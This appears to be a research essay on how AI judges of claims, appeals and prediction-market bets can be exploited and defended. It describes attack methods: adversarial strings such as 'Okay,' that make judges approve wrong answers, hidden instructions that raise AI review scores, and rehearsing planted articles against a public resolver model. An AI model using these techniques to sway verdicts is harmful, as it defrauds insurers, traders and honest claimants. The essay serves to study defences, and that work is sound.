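As with appeals against insurance denials, none of these figures is an error rate for all decisions. The Appeals Centre's 59% also includes many complaints about posts that a platform had left up. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of those cases, and in 52% of cases about posts that a platform had removed.

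The table omits the Appeals Centre's most common result, a default decision for the user. The Centre made 72% of its decisions by default because the platform never supplied the content. Nearly all disputes over suspended accounts ended this way. The Centre makes these decisions without judging whether the suspension was right, so a scammer could win one as easily as an honest creator.

Winning a dispute may achieve little, however. User Rights found that TikTok handled content in line with its decisions in almost 90% of cases, but Meta's platforms did so in only about 13%. Eder and colleagues work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in wider use of the system, but these figures are unlikely to encourage it. Appeals Centre Europe also took 65 days on average to reach a decision. The owner of an account that earns $500 a day would lose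 $32,500 in that time, so they may prefer to pay $7,000 to a broker with a contact inside Meta.

### Whether anyone has exploited an AI appeals judge

None of the cases above involves someone fooling an AI that decides appeals. The misuse of Meta's support assistant comes closest, because the assistant controlled who could get into an account. But the attackers weren't appealing a ban, and the assistant wasn't judging whether one was correct.

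This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. A broker who found wording that reliably won appeals could charge as much as current brokers do without sharing the fee with an insider. Such wording is plausible, since in experiments older language models often reversed correct verdicts when someone challenged them. The exploit would be hard to notice from outside because the platform would record each restored account as a corrected mistake. In the EU, each one would count towards the 30% of decisions that platforms reverse.

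## Do markets expose weak judges or keep the weakness secret?

A person who finds an exploit can use it, sell it, publish it or report it to the operator. The most profitable choice depends on how many cases the finder has and how long the exploit is likely to last.

The billing company whose phrase earns it $35 per doubtful claim would make $7,000 a month if it filed 200 of these claims a month and kept the phrase to itself. If the insurer has a 5% chance of fixing the weakness each month, the phrase lasts 20 months on average and earns $140,000. The company could also license the phrase to nine similar firms for half of what each gains, which would raise its income to $38,500 a month. But the insurer is more likely to notice ten firms using the same phrase. If the chance of a fix rises to 20% a month, the phrase lasts five months on average and earns the company $192,500, so licensing is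 more profitable. At 30%, it earns only about $128,000, and the company would do better not to license it.

Selling the phrase is also risky because buyers want proof that it works, and once they see it they can use it without paying. A buyer who does pay can resell it. Some PTE coaches limit this risk by writing each student a different template.

Publishing the phrase would end the company's income. Publishing makes more sense for someone who has no cases and wants to prove a point, as Perelman did with the BABEL generator. Reporting the phrase to the insurer would pay only if the bounty were more than $140,000, although a researcher with no claims to file might accept far less. The market for software flaws has the same imbalance. Herr, Schneier and Morris write in *Taking Stock* (2017) that malicious buyers will almost always pay more for a flaw than the software's maker will.

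The people with the most to gain from an exploit usually have a reason to keep it secret. It can still become known if somebody else finds it, a buyer passes it on, an opponent who loses money investigates, or the operator notices an odd pattern in the system's verdicts.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Nobody has measured how often claimants independently find the same quirk in an AI judge, but there are figures for software. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. According to CyberScoop, they estimated that outsiders would have found 0.87% of a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. Exploits in the collection lasted 6.9 years on average. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*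 cautions that the collection was small and may have been unusual.

Herr and colleagues got a higher figure, finding that two or more independent parties had reported 12.7% of more than 2,600 flaws in browsers, phones and other software. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of the study had put Chrome's rate about three percentage points higher, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's testing software had generated.

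These figures measure different things. RAND's collection held flaws that their owners wanted to keep secret, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had chosen to report, which are probably easier to find. Their 12.7% isn't an annual rate, and it misses some rediscoveries because later searchers can't report a flaw that the maker has already fixed. In their joint talk *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon (2017) noted that the time interval chosen can change the rate significantly.

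AI tools have probably made both sets of figures out of date. In the email discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimates that people report perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, more than once, and Greg KH (2026), a maintainer of the Linux kernel, describes different groups reporting the same bug within a few days. These are maintainers' impressions rather than careful counts, but they fit the results of *HoF-Bench* (2026), which had ten models look for 95 known flaws. Four runs of the best model found 65, and one run of each of the four leading models found about 68. Two people using different models may therefore find many of the same weaknesses. But the benchmark consists of flaws that AI had already discovered, so the overlap may be smaller for flaws in general.

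It is unclear whether quirks in AI judges would be rediscovered faster or slower than flaws in software such as Linux. Rediscovery could be faster because two claimants could use the same quirk with different wording, and because several operators may rely on the same underlying model, which gives more people a reason to search it. But it could be slower because anyone can read Linux's source code, while a clinic may wait weeks for a single yes or no from an insurer.

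A bigger difference is that many of the people who look for software flaws intend to report them, while a second billing company that finds the phrase has the same reason to keep quiet as the first. Rediscovery then produces two secret users instead of a fix. It may still shorten the time the phrase stays useful, because a company that suspects a rival also knows the phrase has less reason to use it sparingly, and heavier use makes the pattern easier to see.

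### Losing opponents and odd patterns

An insurer that approves a doubtful claim loses money, but the approval looks like any other. The insurer can search its records for phrases associated with high approval rates, though it doesn't know which phrase to look for. If it tests 10,000 harmless phrases with a false alarm rate of 1%, about 100 will look suspicious by chance.

Patterns are easier to spot when an independent source gives the right answer. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* describes an April 2026 bet on the temperature in Paris that depended on a single airport sensor. The sensor's readings contradicted every other weather source in the city, and one trader won more than $21,000. Authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with the sensor, possibly with a hairdryer.

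A weakness can be exposed too late to help the people who lost. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which depended on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the deadline, the map falsely showed the town as captured. The change soon disappeared, and the institute called it unapproved and fired a staff member, but Polymarket had already resolved the bet to "yes".

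### When token holders decide

Prediction markets should be good at exposing weak judges. Every contract has a trader on each side, so a wrong verdict that benefits one trader gives the other a financial reason to expose it. The records of Polymarket's current system, which uses human judges, show how well that incentive works in practice.

Anyone who disagrees with a proposed outcome has between two hours and two days to challenge it. If a challenge reaches a vote, holders of the UMA token decide it over two to four days, with votes weighted by the tokens behind them. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens, so a voter does best by predicting what the majority will say, which economists call a Keynesian beauty contest. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, explains that this usually works because the truth is the obvious answer for voters to settle on.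 But voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back something else. At the time of the survey, five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes.

The best-known failure was a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. No deal existed, but voters chose "yes", which settled about $7 million in bets. ForkLog reports that one holder cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, about 25% of the votes. Gensyn says this holder forced the result, but 25% isn't a majority, so others must have voted "yes" too. Astral Codex Ten says a group of traders who had bet on "yes" lobbied voters while Polymarket's staff were out of the office. An employee recommended "no" with two minutes left, then switched to "yes" because it was too late to change the result. The final vote was 99% for "yes". The rule that punishes voters in the minority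 would help explain why so many others voted that way.

Voters can also have money on the disputes they decide. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. CryptoRank adds that nine wallets hold half the voting power and have been on the winning side of nearly every dispute they voted in. That record is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it seems, since a large holder who always voted for the obvious answer would also nearly always win.

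Most disputes aren't attacks. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 3,323 votes and found that 53.93% ended in "too early", meaning someone had proposed an outcome before the rules allowed one. Other disputes are about what a word means. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes one over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace.

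The market exposed this weakness. UMA's votes and Polymarket's trades are on public blockchains, so journalists could compare them, and traders who lost had reason to complain. But exposure didn't fix it. The *Journal* found conflicts of interest more than a year after the minerals vote, and *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a July 2026 lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation. *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reports that Polymarket is now testing a new version with interchangeable resolution systems. This could make it easier to try a different kind of judge.

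### Hall's proposal to fix the judge in advance

In his a16z crypto essay, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposes letting a fixed model and prompt settle bets. The contract's creator would record the model, the prompt and the permitted information sources on a blockchain so that nobody could change them later. Traders could inspect all three and stay away if they didn't like them.

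The model's main attraction is that it owns no tokens and has no bet on the outcome, so nobody can bribe it. Hall accepts that it will make mistakes, but argues that traders can allow for them in the price if they know which model will settle the bet. He also accepts that someone could plant stories in the sources the model reads or, with much more effort, corrupt its training data. He recommends starting with small contracts. Hall works with a16z's research lab and advises blockchain companies, so he isn't neutral, but he states the risks openly.

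If traders can inspect an AI judge's model and prompt, attackers can use them to rehearse. Suppose a trader holds a large "yes" position in a contract that resolves in three months. She can run the same model with the same prompt, add a draft news article to the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Kota puts the cost of an existing AI resolver, UMA's OOTruthBot, at about half a cent per question, so 10,000 rehearsals would cost $50. She would then need to publish only the version that worked, on a site the judge is likely to read. The article might not need to contain any false facts, since Wang and colleagues often misled Jev with comments that added no facts to the record.

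Fixing a model's weaknesses doesn't stop people from tampering with the evidence it reads. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) warns that traders may publish misleading evidence or hide instructions in documents, and recommends testing AI resolvers against fabricated and conflicting sources. It also recommends that contracts name the admissible sources before trading starts and that people have time to challenge a proposed outcome. A short list of sources makes it harder to plant false evidence but leaves the contract dependent on each source, as the cases of the Paris sensor and the Ukrainian map show.

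Traders can also inspect a contract's wording, but it is uncertain how much this reveals. Wen and colleagues asked language models to predict from the rules alone which bets would be disputed, and the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hall's group did better in Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (2026), where a model trained on graded contract rules picked the disputed contract out of a pair about three times in four. The two scores aren't directly comparable, and Hall's group excluded disputes that were merely premature, which may have little to do with unclear wording. Traders could use such a tool to find loopholes, a use one reader suggested for lawyers.

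### Combining a model with a vote

Gensyn, a company that develops AI oracles, proposes letting a model answer first and allowing token holders to overturn it only by a large majority. Let ε be the model's error rate and α the share of votes needed to overturn its answer. An attacker who wants a wrong outcome needs α of the votes if the model was right. If the model was wrong, the attacker only has to block the correction, which takes 1 − α. Gensyn defines the system's vulnerability as

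δ = max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα},

where each term multiplies the chance of a situation by how easy the attack then is. For a model that errs 5% of the time, a simple majority gives δ = 0.475, while a threshold of 95% brings it down to 0.0475.

The design protects correct verdicts very well, but it would also let anyone with more than 5% of the votes block the correction of a wrong one. UMA's votes are so concentrated that several holders could probably each do this alone.

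The calculation also assumes that the model's answer doesn't depend on who has bet what. That is true when the model reads honest sources, but if a trader plants an article because of her bet, her position affects the answer and the guarantee fails. Gensyn leaves the manipulation of sources to later work. It also acknowledges that a model's errors tend to follow patterns that attackers can learn, which makes it easier to target one particular wrong answer.

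### How accurate model judges are

Kota's May 2026 study tested three language models on 1,189 Kalshi questions whose outcomes were already known. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. All three read the same search results.

| Method | Questions answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | All | 82.42% |
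| Majority vote of three models | All | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by the models' confidence | All | 83.43% |
| Vote after the models debated | All | 76.11% |
| All three agree | 978 | 88.34% |
| All three agree, with high confidence | 563 | 97.87% |

Answering "no" every time would have been right on 59% of the questions. Voting helped very little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

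The figures don't support Kota's explanation that the debate did poorly because confident models talked others out of correct answers. Only 88 answers changed during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. The models in the debate experiment must therefore have been less accurate before they read each other's arguments, for a reason the study doesn't identify.

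Agreement is more useful for deciding which questions to send to a person. When the models split two to one, the majority was right only 57.82% of the time. A platform could let the models settle the 47% of questions on which they agreed with high confidence and leave the rest to people, but about 2.1% of the automatic verdicts would still be wrong. Kota also set the confidence threshold using the same questions, so accuracy on new ones may be lower. The results also don't cover deliberate attempts to mislead the models. A planted article that all three read could make them agree on the wrong answer.

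Some of the errors were predictable. On a question about whether the S&P 500 would pass a certain level, the search returned only old forecasts. The index had passed that level, but all three models answered "no" because they found no proof of it. A trader who noticed this pattern could bet on "no" whenever good evidence was likely to be hard to find.

Accuracy also depends on the subject. The weighted vote was right on 92.9% of sports questions but only 58% of those about companies. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a test of a single model on 1,660 Polymarket bets, each with more than $100,000 in trading. Kota reports that the model was right on 89.3% of all the bets and 99.7% of the sports bets. Heavily traded events get more news coverage, so these were probably easier than average. Newer models would probably do better on all of these tests, but no model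 can reliably supply a fact that its search results leave out. A real judge must also be able to answer "too early", the most common result of UMA's votes, but Kota's models could only answer "yes" or "no".

### Whether anyone has lost money this way

There is no documented case of a trader losing money because someone manipulated a language model that settled a bet. The failures Gensyn lists, including a $114 million price manipulation in 2022, involved thin markets, faulty data or token votes, and none had a language model as judge. The lack of cases is weak evidence that model judges would be safe, because the largest platforms still leave disputed outcomes to people.

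Columbia Journalism Review found that Polymarket's AI-generated timelines for the 2028 US presidential election cited Associated Press articles that don't exist. The timelines inform traders and don't settle bets, but an AI judge that read one as evidence might repeat the error in its verdict.

### What the price can reveal

Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. An AI judge always says "yes" if it happens, but also wrongly says "yes" in 10% of the cases where it doesn't. A contract that pays $1 on a "yes" verdict is then worth

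0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37,

or 37 cents. Traders who know about the judge's habit will pay about that much. The price is a good forecast of the verdict, but it overstates the chance of the event by seven percentage points. Nobody can work backwards from the price alone, because many combinations give the same figure.

| Chance of the event | Wrong "yes" when it doesn't happen | Fair price |
|---|---|---|
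| 37% | 0% | 37 cents |
| 30% | 10% | 37 cents |
| 21.25% | 20% | 37 cents |
| 10% | 30% | 37 cents |

A platform could open a second contract on the same event and have a careful human panel settle it. If that contract traded at 30 cents, the seven-cent gap would suggest that traders expect the AI judge to say "yes" more often than the panel. But a gap of zero wouldn't prove the judge was accurate. If the AI judge also wrongly said "no" in 23.3% of the cases where the event did happen, the two kinds of error would cancel out and both contracts would trade at 30 cents, even though the judge was wrong 14% of the time.

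The market can reward a trader for publishing the judge's habit. If she discovers it while the contract trades at 30 cents, she can buy 100,000 contracts, publish her evidence and sell once the price reaches 37 cents. She would make up to $7,000 without waiting for the verdict. The billing company can't profit this way, because publishing its phrase would not make its claims worth more.

Traders have a reason to hide an exploit that requires action. If a trader knows how to plant an article that raises the chance of a "yes" verdict from 37% to 67%, buying 100,000 "yes" contracts at 37 cents would earn her $30,000 on average, before the cost of planting it. If she published the method, traders on the other side could plant their own articles, or the platform could cancel the contract, so she does better to stay silent. Her purchases may push up the price, from which others could infer that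 somebody expects a "yes", but not why.

### When markets bring weaknesses to light

Markets are more likely to reveal a judge's standing biases than a secret way to manipulate it. Manipulation comes to light only if someone who loses from it can see the material that swayed the judge, can tell independently that the verdict was wrong, and has lost enough to justify investigating. How often these conditions are met varies a lot between fields.

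| Field | Who loses from an exploit | Can they see the submission? | Does the right answer emerge later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tests | Universities and honest candidates | No | Partly, from how well students cope |
| Health claims | The insurer, then people who pay premiums | The insurer can | Only if someone checks the medical records |
| Arbitration | The other party | Yes | Rarely, and awards are often confidential |
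| Prediction markets | Traders on the other side | Yes, if the judge's sources are public | Usually |

A prediction market with public sources and a clear outcome comes closest to meeting these conditions. Language tests and health claims are much further from meeting them, yet a repeat player in those fields can use the same exploit thousands of times. Operators there can't count on a losing opponent to find the weakness.

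## What operators can change: secrecy, audits, several judges and retraining

An operator that can't rely on the losing side to find a weakness has to make exploits less profitable itself. In the payoff formula, it can raise the cost of searching (K), the expected penalty (q × F) or the cost of each use (c), or reduce how far an exploit shifts the verdict (Δp). Nearly every way of doing this also puts some burden on honest claimants.

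### Secrecy

Keeping the model, its instructions and the pass marks secret raises K, but claimants pay K only once, so secrecy mostly stops those with few claims, who would have done the least damage. If secrecy triples the billing company's search cost to $60,000, the company needs 1,715 claims to recover it, up from 572. A clinic with 1,000 doubtful claims would now give up, while a firm with 10,000 would still make $290,000.

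Secrecy also favours insiders. K is close to zero for a former employee who remembers the instructions, and that knowledge is worth more when fewer people have it.

Secrecy keeps honest claimants from learning the reasons for a decision. A doctor who learns only that a request failed can't tell whether she forgot a document or the software made a mistake, so she doesn't know what to appeal. An operator can avoid much of this problem by publishing its criteria and using them to explain each refusal, while keeping the model and exact instructions secret. For example, a patient needs to know that the insurer requires six weeks of physiotherapy, but not which model reads the letter.

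Even that limited secrecy may protect less than it seems to. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write hidden instructions that raise a paper's score with an open-source AI reviewer, then tested it on commercial models it had not been trained against. Gemini 3 Flash Preview accepted 19.9% of the papers that deserved rejection without the hidden text and 84.1% with it. For GPT-5.4, the figure rose from 32.7% to 51.6%. Secrecy probably works better against people exploiting quirks of style, because most of those quirks did not carry over from one model to another in the BITE experiments.

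### Fewer attempts and less feedback

An operator can also limit how often people may submit and how much information each answer gives them. Wang and colleagues needed an average of 14.3 queries to flip one of Jev's verdicts without adding facts, and each query returned a probability or a score. A limit of three attempts with yes-or-no answers would probably have stopped many of those attacks.

The same limit would hurt a doctor who finds out about missing documents one refusal at a time. A fairer rule would count only resubmissions that add no new facts. A doctor with a new test result could still resubmit, but nobody could keep rewording the same facts. Limits like these don't stop a repeat player from spreading its trials over hundreds of patients, or an attacker from preparing the text on another model, as Xin and colleagues did.

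### Audits and penalties

An exploit pays for nobody if each use loses money on average, that is, if Δp × S − c − q × F is below zero. This gives the deterrence condition:

q × F > Δp × S − c

In the billing example, Δp × S is 0.10 × $500, or $50, and c is $5, so the expected penalty must exceed $45. If the penalty is $1,000, the insurer has to detect more than 4.5% of uses. It detected only 1%, which is why the phrase was profitable.

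A company with fewer cases is easier to deter because it spreads the cost of finding a weakness over fewer cases. With 1,000 cases, a $20,000 search adds $20 to the cost of each case, and detecting 2.5% of uses is enough to deter the company.

Auditors can miss the exploit even in claims they audit. If they recognise the phrase half the time, the insurer has to audit more than 9% of claims at random. At $50 per audit, that costs about $4.50 per claim filed, and honest clinics also have to find the records and wait.

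A huge penalty with very few audits looks like a cheaper way to meet the condition. The trouble is that audits sometimes accuse honest people. If they wrongly find an exploit in a share f of honest claims, a claimant who stays honest still expects to lose f × F. Only the difference deters anyone:

(q − f) × F > Δp × S − c

| Penalty (F) | Detection needed if audits never accuse honest claimants | Detection needed if they accuse 1% | Expected loss per honest claim at 1% |
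|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4.5% | 5.5% | $10 |
| $5,000 | 0.9% | 1.9% | $50 |
| $45,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | $450 |

With a $45,000 penalty, an honest clinic would expect to lose $450 on every $500 claim, and many clinics would stop filing. If the audits accused honest and dishonest claimants equally often, no penalty would deter cheating. An error rate of 1% is not especially pessimistic, because the small test of Pearson's template detector couldn't rule out a rate of 6%.

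Large penalties are also hard to collect from scammers with throwaway accounts, or from coaches whose students bear the penalty.

### Several judges

Operators can also have several models judge each case and follow the majority. Suppose the billing company's phrase makes a judge approve 10% of the doubtful claims that it would otherwise have rejected. If three judges make this mistake independently, two or more of them make it on only 2.8% of claims. The phrase is then worth $14 per claim, and after $5 in staff time and a $10 expected penalty, the company loses $1 each time it uses the phrase. But if the judges always make the mistake together, Δp stays at 10% even though the insurer pays for two extra judges.

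Real judges fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families three sets of 1,000 questions about everyday reasoning, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

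Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel is equivalent to k independent judges if φ is 0, and to one judge if φ is 1. On the first set φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

The majority was right on 72.0% of the first set, compared with the roughly 94% expected if the judges had erred independently. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one set and better on the other two. But an operator may not know in advance which judge is best, and on the first set the panel did better than a judge picked at random, who would be right about 67.5% of the time on average.

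Judges built on models from different developers still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors remained across different model families, instruction styles and training seeds.

These were errors on ordinary questions, and a deliberate attack can make judges agree even more. Xin and colleagues' AI reviewer uses one model to rate each paper four times. In 140 papers with hidden instructions, the typical spread of the four ratings (their standard deviation) fell from 0.88 to 0.09, and usually all four were 6, the lowest score that meant acceptance. The wording of the four reviews varied as much as before, so an editor might have taken them for four separate opinions.

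A panel of different models should therefore help most against quirks that the models don't share, such as Gemini's bias towards special characters, which o3-mini penalised. It should help least against errors that all of them miss, like the wrong maths answers that a strict panel of three still accepted 55% of the time. A strict panel also rejects more valid claims. If each of three judges wrongly rejects 5% of valid claims and all three must approve, honest claimants could lose about 14% of theirs when the errors are independent.

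### Retraining on known exploits

An operator with a list of exploits can train its judge to reject them. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) describes a program that makes such lists. The program uses the judge model's predictions to generate short strings that could plausibly begin an answer, then keeps the ones that change the verdict on a wrong answer from "no" to "yes".

The researchers tried this on six general-purpose judges and four sets of questions, mostly in maths. When a string replaced the whole answer, the false positive rate was above 90% in 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and question set, even though the judges were given the correct answers. That rate counts a question as a false positive if any string in the pool worked, and some pools held hundreds. A typical single string worked on about 30% of questions. Some strings were as simple as the word "Okay" and a comma,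 which got Qwen3-30B to approve between 50% and 87% of wrong answers, depending on the question set.

Adding a string to a wrong solution is closer to what a claimant would do, and it worked much less often. It succeeded 27.5% of the time with Llama 3.2 3B and at most 23% of the time with the Qwen and Gemma judges, but 58.1% of the time with Omni-Judge, a specialised judge outside the six.

The team then retrained three judges on 10,000 examples each. Half were correct answers to approve, and the rest included wrong answers and known strings to reject. The table shows how often the judges approved new strings submitted in place of an answer. These strings were found on other families of models.

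| Judge | Before retraining | Trained on strings in the proportions found | Trained equally on nine kinds of string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 30.4% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Retraining almost eliminated the weakness in Qwen3-30B, and the retrained judges still accepted nearly all correct answers. The first method failed on Omni-Judge because a few kinds of string dominated its training list, while most of the new strings that fooled it were of another kind. In a further test, Omni-Judge approved 99.9% of the new strings after retraining on a lopsided list of 50, far more than without retraining. After retraining on a list of five, it rejected 16.5% of correct answers. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures may be partly luck.

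An operator's own list of exploits is also likely to be skewed toward those that were easiest to catch. Pearson's list, for example, leaves out the templates that coaches sell privately.

SafeReview tests whether repeated retraining helps. It alternates between training one model to write hidden instructions and training the AI reviewer to give the same review with or without them. The original reviewer accepted 30.1% of papers that deserved rejection when there was no attack and 48.3% when there was. One round of retraining reduced the latter figure to 40.5%, and repeated rounds reduced it to 38.2%. Against a larger attacker, the reviewer accepted 56.4% before retraining, 46.6% after one round and 45.3% after repeated rounds. Retraining therefore removed only about half of the increase caused by the attacks, mostly in the first round. When there was no attack, the retrained reviewer rejected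 fewer good papers than the original, so retraining didn't harm honest authors.

Xin and colleagues also tried a filter that rejects any paper in which it detects hidden instructions. It let through only 10.6% of the bad papers but rejected 88.1% of the good ones, which they call severe over-blocking. But the good papers in this test seem to have contained hidden instructions too. If so, a working filter should have rejected them, and the 88.1% doesn't show how often it would reject an honest author's paper.

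Instructing the judge is cheaper than retraining it but less effective. Wang and colleagues told Jev that outside comments were unverified opinions and must not change its answer. This warning blocked 55% of the comments that had worked before. When they reran the attack with the warning in place, it succeeded only 30% less often.

### Human review of AI drafts

If a reviewer catches a share r of the wrong approvals, the exploit's effect falls to (1 − r) × Δp. In the billing example, the reviewer would have to catch more than 70% of the wrong approvals to make the phrase unprofitable. Whether people catch that many seems to depend heavily on the task.

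The most encouraging experiment concerns debt collection lawsuits in Los Angeles. Companies that buy old debts ask the court for judgments against people who mostly never respond, and court staff have about four minutes to check each request. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 of these requests and found six with serious defects, none of which the court had rejected. In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without an AI assistant, which said whether each legal requirement was met and quoted the passage it relied on. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few on points that unaided students got right. However, the students had up to ten minutes per case, and nobody had written the filings to mislead the assistant.

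*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

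General training about AI may not be enough. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of such training, could consult ChatGPT about fictitious patients. Those given advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than those given error-free advice. AI-Rx, a physician's newsletter, reports that the error-free group scored 84.9% and the other group 14 percentage points less. More specific training can at least change how people use a tool. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, gave some Pakistani judges an AI assistant and training in how to use it. The training seems to have led them to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, where answers are hard to check, and to use the assistant more to improve their own text.

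One likely reason the law students and the radiologists differed is that the students could check a quotation against the file in seconds, while the radiologists could only look at the same image again. If so, quotations would protect well against invented facts but less well against exploits, because the phrase that swayed the AI really is in the file.

Reviewers may also check less as the AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts were wrong, although 30% were, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. An operator can test how careful its reviewers are by occasionally giving them a draft it knows is wrong. It can't learn this from how much they edit, because a good draft needs few changes. In a pilot study of AI-written clinical notes, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left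 14.9% of notes untouched, which could reflect good drafts or careless checking.

### Making the exploit worthless

The surest way to stop wording from affecting a verdict is not to show it to the judge. For example, an insurer can confirm that a patient had six weeks of physiotherapy from the physiotherapist's records, or from its own if it paid for the sessions. The wording of the clinic's letter then has no effect, so Δp is zero.

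Showing an AI judge the evidence alongside the claim does not always prevent it from being misled. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false statement about an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence.

Wang and colleagues propose a rule called the Provenance Gate. The operator labels each piece of text by its source and runs the judge without anything from unauthorised sources. If that text would change the verdict, the change doesn't take effect. The gate blocked all 75 attacks that had succeeded against Jev. Attackers can't get round it with better wording, because the verdict it returns never depends on their text.

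The gate needs correct labels, and it does not stop false information in a trusted source, such as the altered map of Myrnohrad. An outsider's valid correction also has no effect unless an authorised person checks it and adds it to the record. Patients whose records are on paper or in another country would depend on that person having time to do this.

Where no trusted record exists, an operator can limit rewards to things that are expensive to fake. If faking costs more than Δp × S, or $50 in the billing example, the exploit loses money even if nobody detects it. But the requirement has to be easy for honest people to meet, or it repeats the problem of the school that made parents buy 99 useless books. A short live conversation about an essay might qualify, since a candidate who can write English needs only a few minutes for it, while one who has only memorised a template would need months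 of study. The test company would have to pay someone to hold the conversation, or use an AI examiner that might have quirks of its own.

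## Paying people to report weaknesses

An operator can repair only the weaknesses it knows about, and the claimants who know most about them usually gain by keeping quiet. Software companies have long paid bounties to people who report security flaws. Google paid $17.1 million in 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

No public bounty seems to exist for weaknesses in an AI that decides grades, insurance claims or legal disputes. Evidence on whether one would work has to come mostly from contests that offered prizes for attacking language models and from bounties that AI companies run on their own products.

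### How a bounty for an adjudicator would run

An insurer that wants people to report phrases that get doubtful claims approved would first need a test copy of its AI judge. The copy would use the same model and instructions, but decide old claims with the patients' personal details removed. Testers could then try a phrase in seconds without filing a real claim.

A test copy would also make it easier for a dishonest billing company to search for phrases that change a verdict. But the insurer can record everything that testers try and use software to pick out any edit that changed a verdict. It would therefore learn of a phrase found this way even if the company didn't report it.

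To claim the bounty, a tester submits an edit, such as a phrase and where to put it. The insurer's software applies the edit to, say, 200 rejected claims that the tester has never seen, and separately adds a neutral phrase to the same claims. If the tester's phrase turns 20 rejections into approvals and the neutral one turns two, the tester's phrase raises the approval rate by about nine percentage points more than the neutral one. The insurer has to keep these claims hidden because someone who tries hundreds of phrases on the same few claims will find some that work by chance.

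The insurer also has to decide how large an effect a weakness must have to qualify for payment. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026) covers prompt injections that hijack another user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. That threshold would be far too strict for an insurer, because the phrase in the billing example changes only one verdict in ten but still earns the billing company $35 per claim.

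Next, someone has to check that the edit doesn't change the merits of the claim. If the edit is a fixed phrase, a reviewer can just read it. If the tester submits a rewriting procedure, which produces different text each time, reviewers can compare pairs of letters without knowing which version won approval, and reject the report if one version contains a fact that the other lacks. Without this check, the insurer could pay mostly for invented evidence, which accounted for most of JevOut's successes against Jev.

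After paying, the insurer repairs the weakness and tests the same edit again to check the repair. It should also rerun some valid claims, because a judge that rejected every claim would pass the first test. The tester can publish after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, even if the insurer hasn't finished the repair. Otherwise, the insurer could pay the bounty to keep the weakness secret and never repair it.

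Testers also need a promise that the insurer won't sue them or close their accounts for testing within the rules. According to the website Liora, OpenAI has made such a promise to researchers who act in good faith. But an insurer's promise would not bind prosecutors and would not normally cover real claims. A clinic that had already used the phrase on 500 claims would be confessing by reporting it, and might have to repay more than the bounty. The insurer could forgive past use by whoever reports the phrase first, but then some cheating would go unpunished.

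### What a bounty has to pay

For someone who already has the phrase, the choice depends on how many doubtful claims they still expect to file.

| Claims still to file | Gain from using the phrase | Effect of reporting it for $5,000 instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35 | $4,965 better off |
| 100 | $3,500 | $1,500 better off |
| 143 | $5,005 | $5 worse off |
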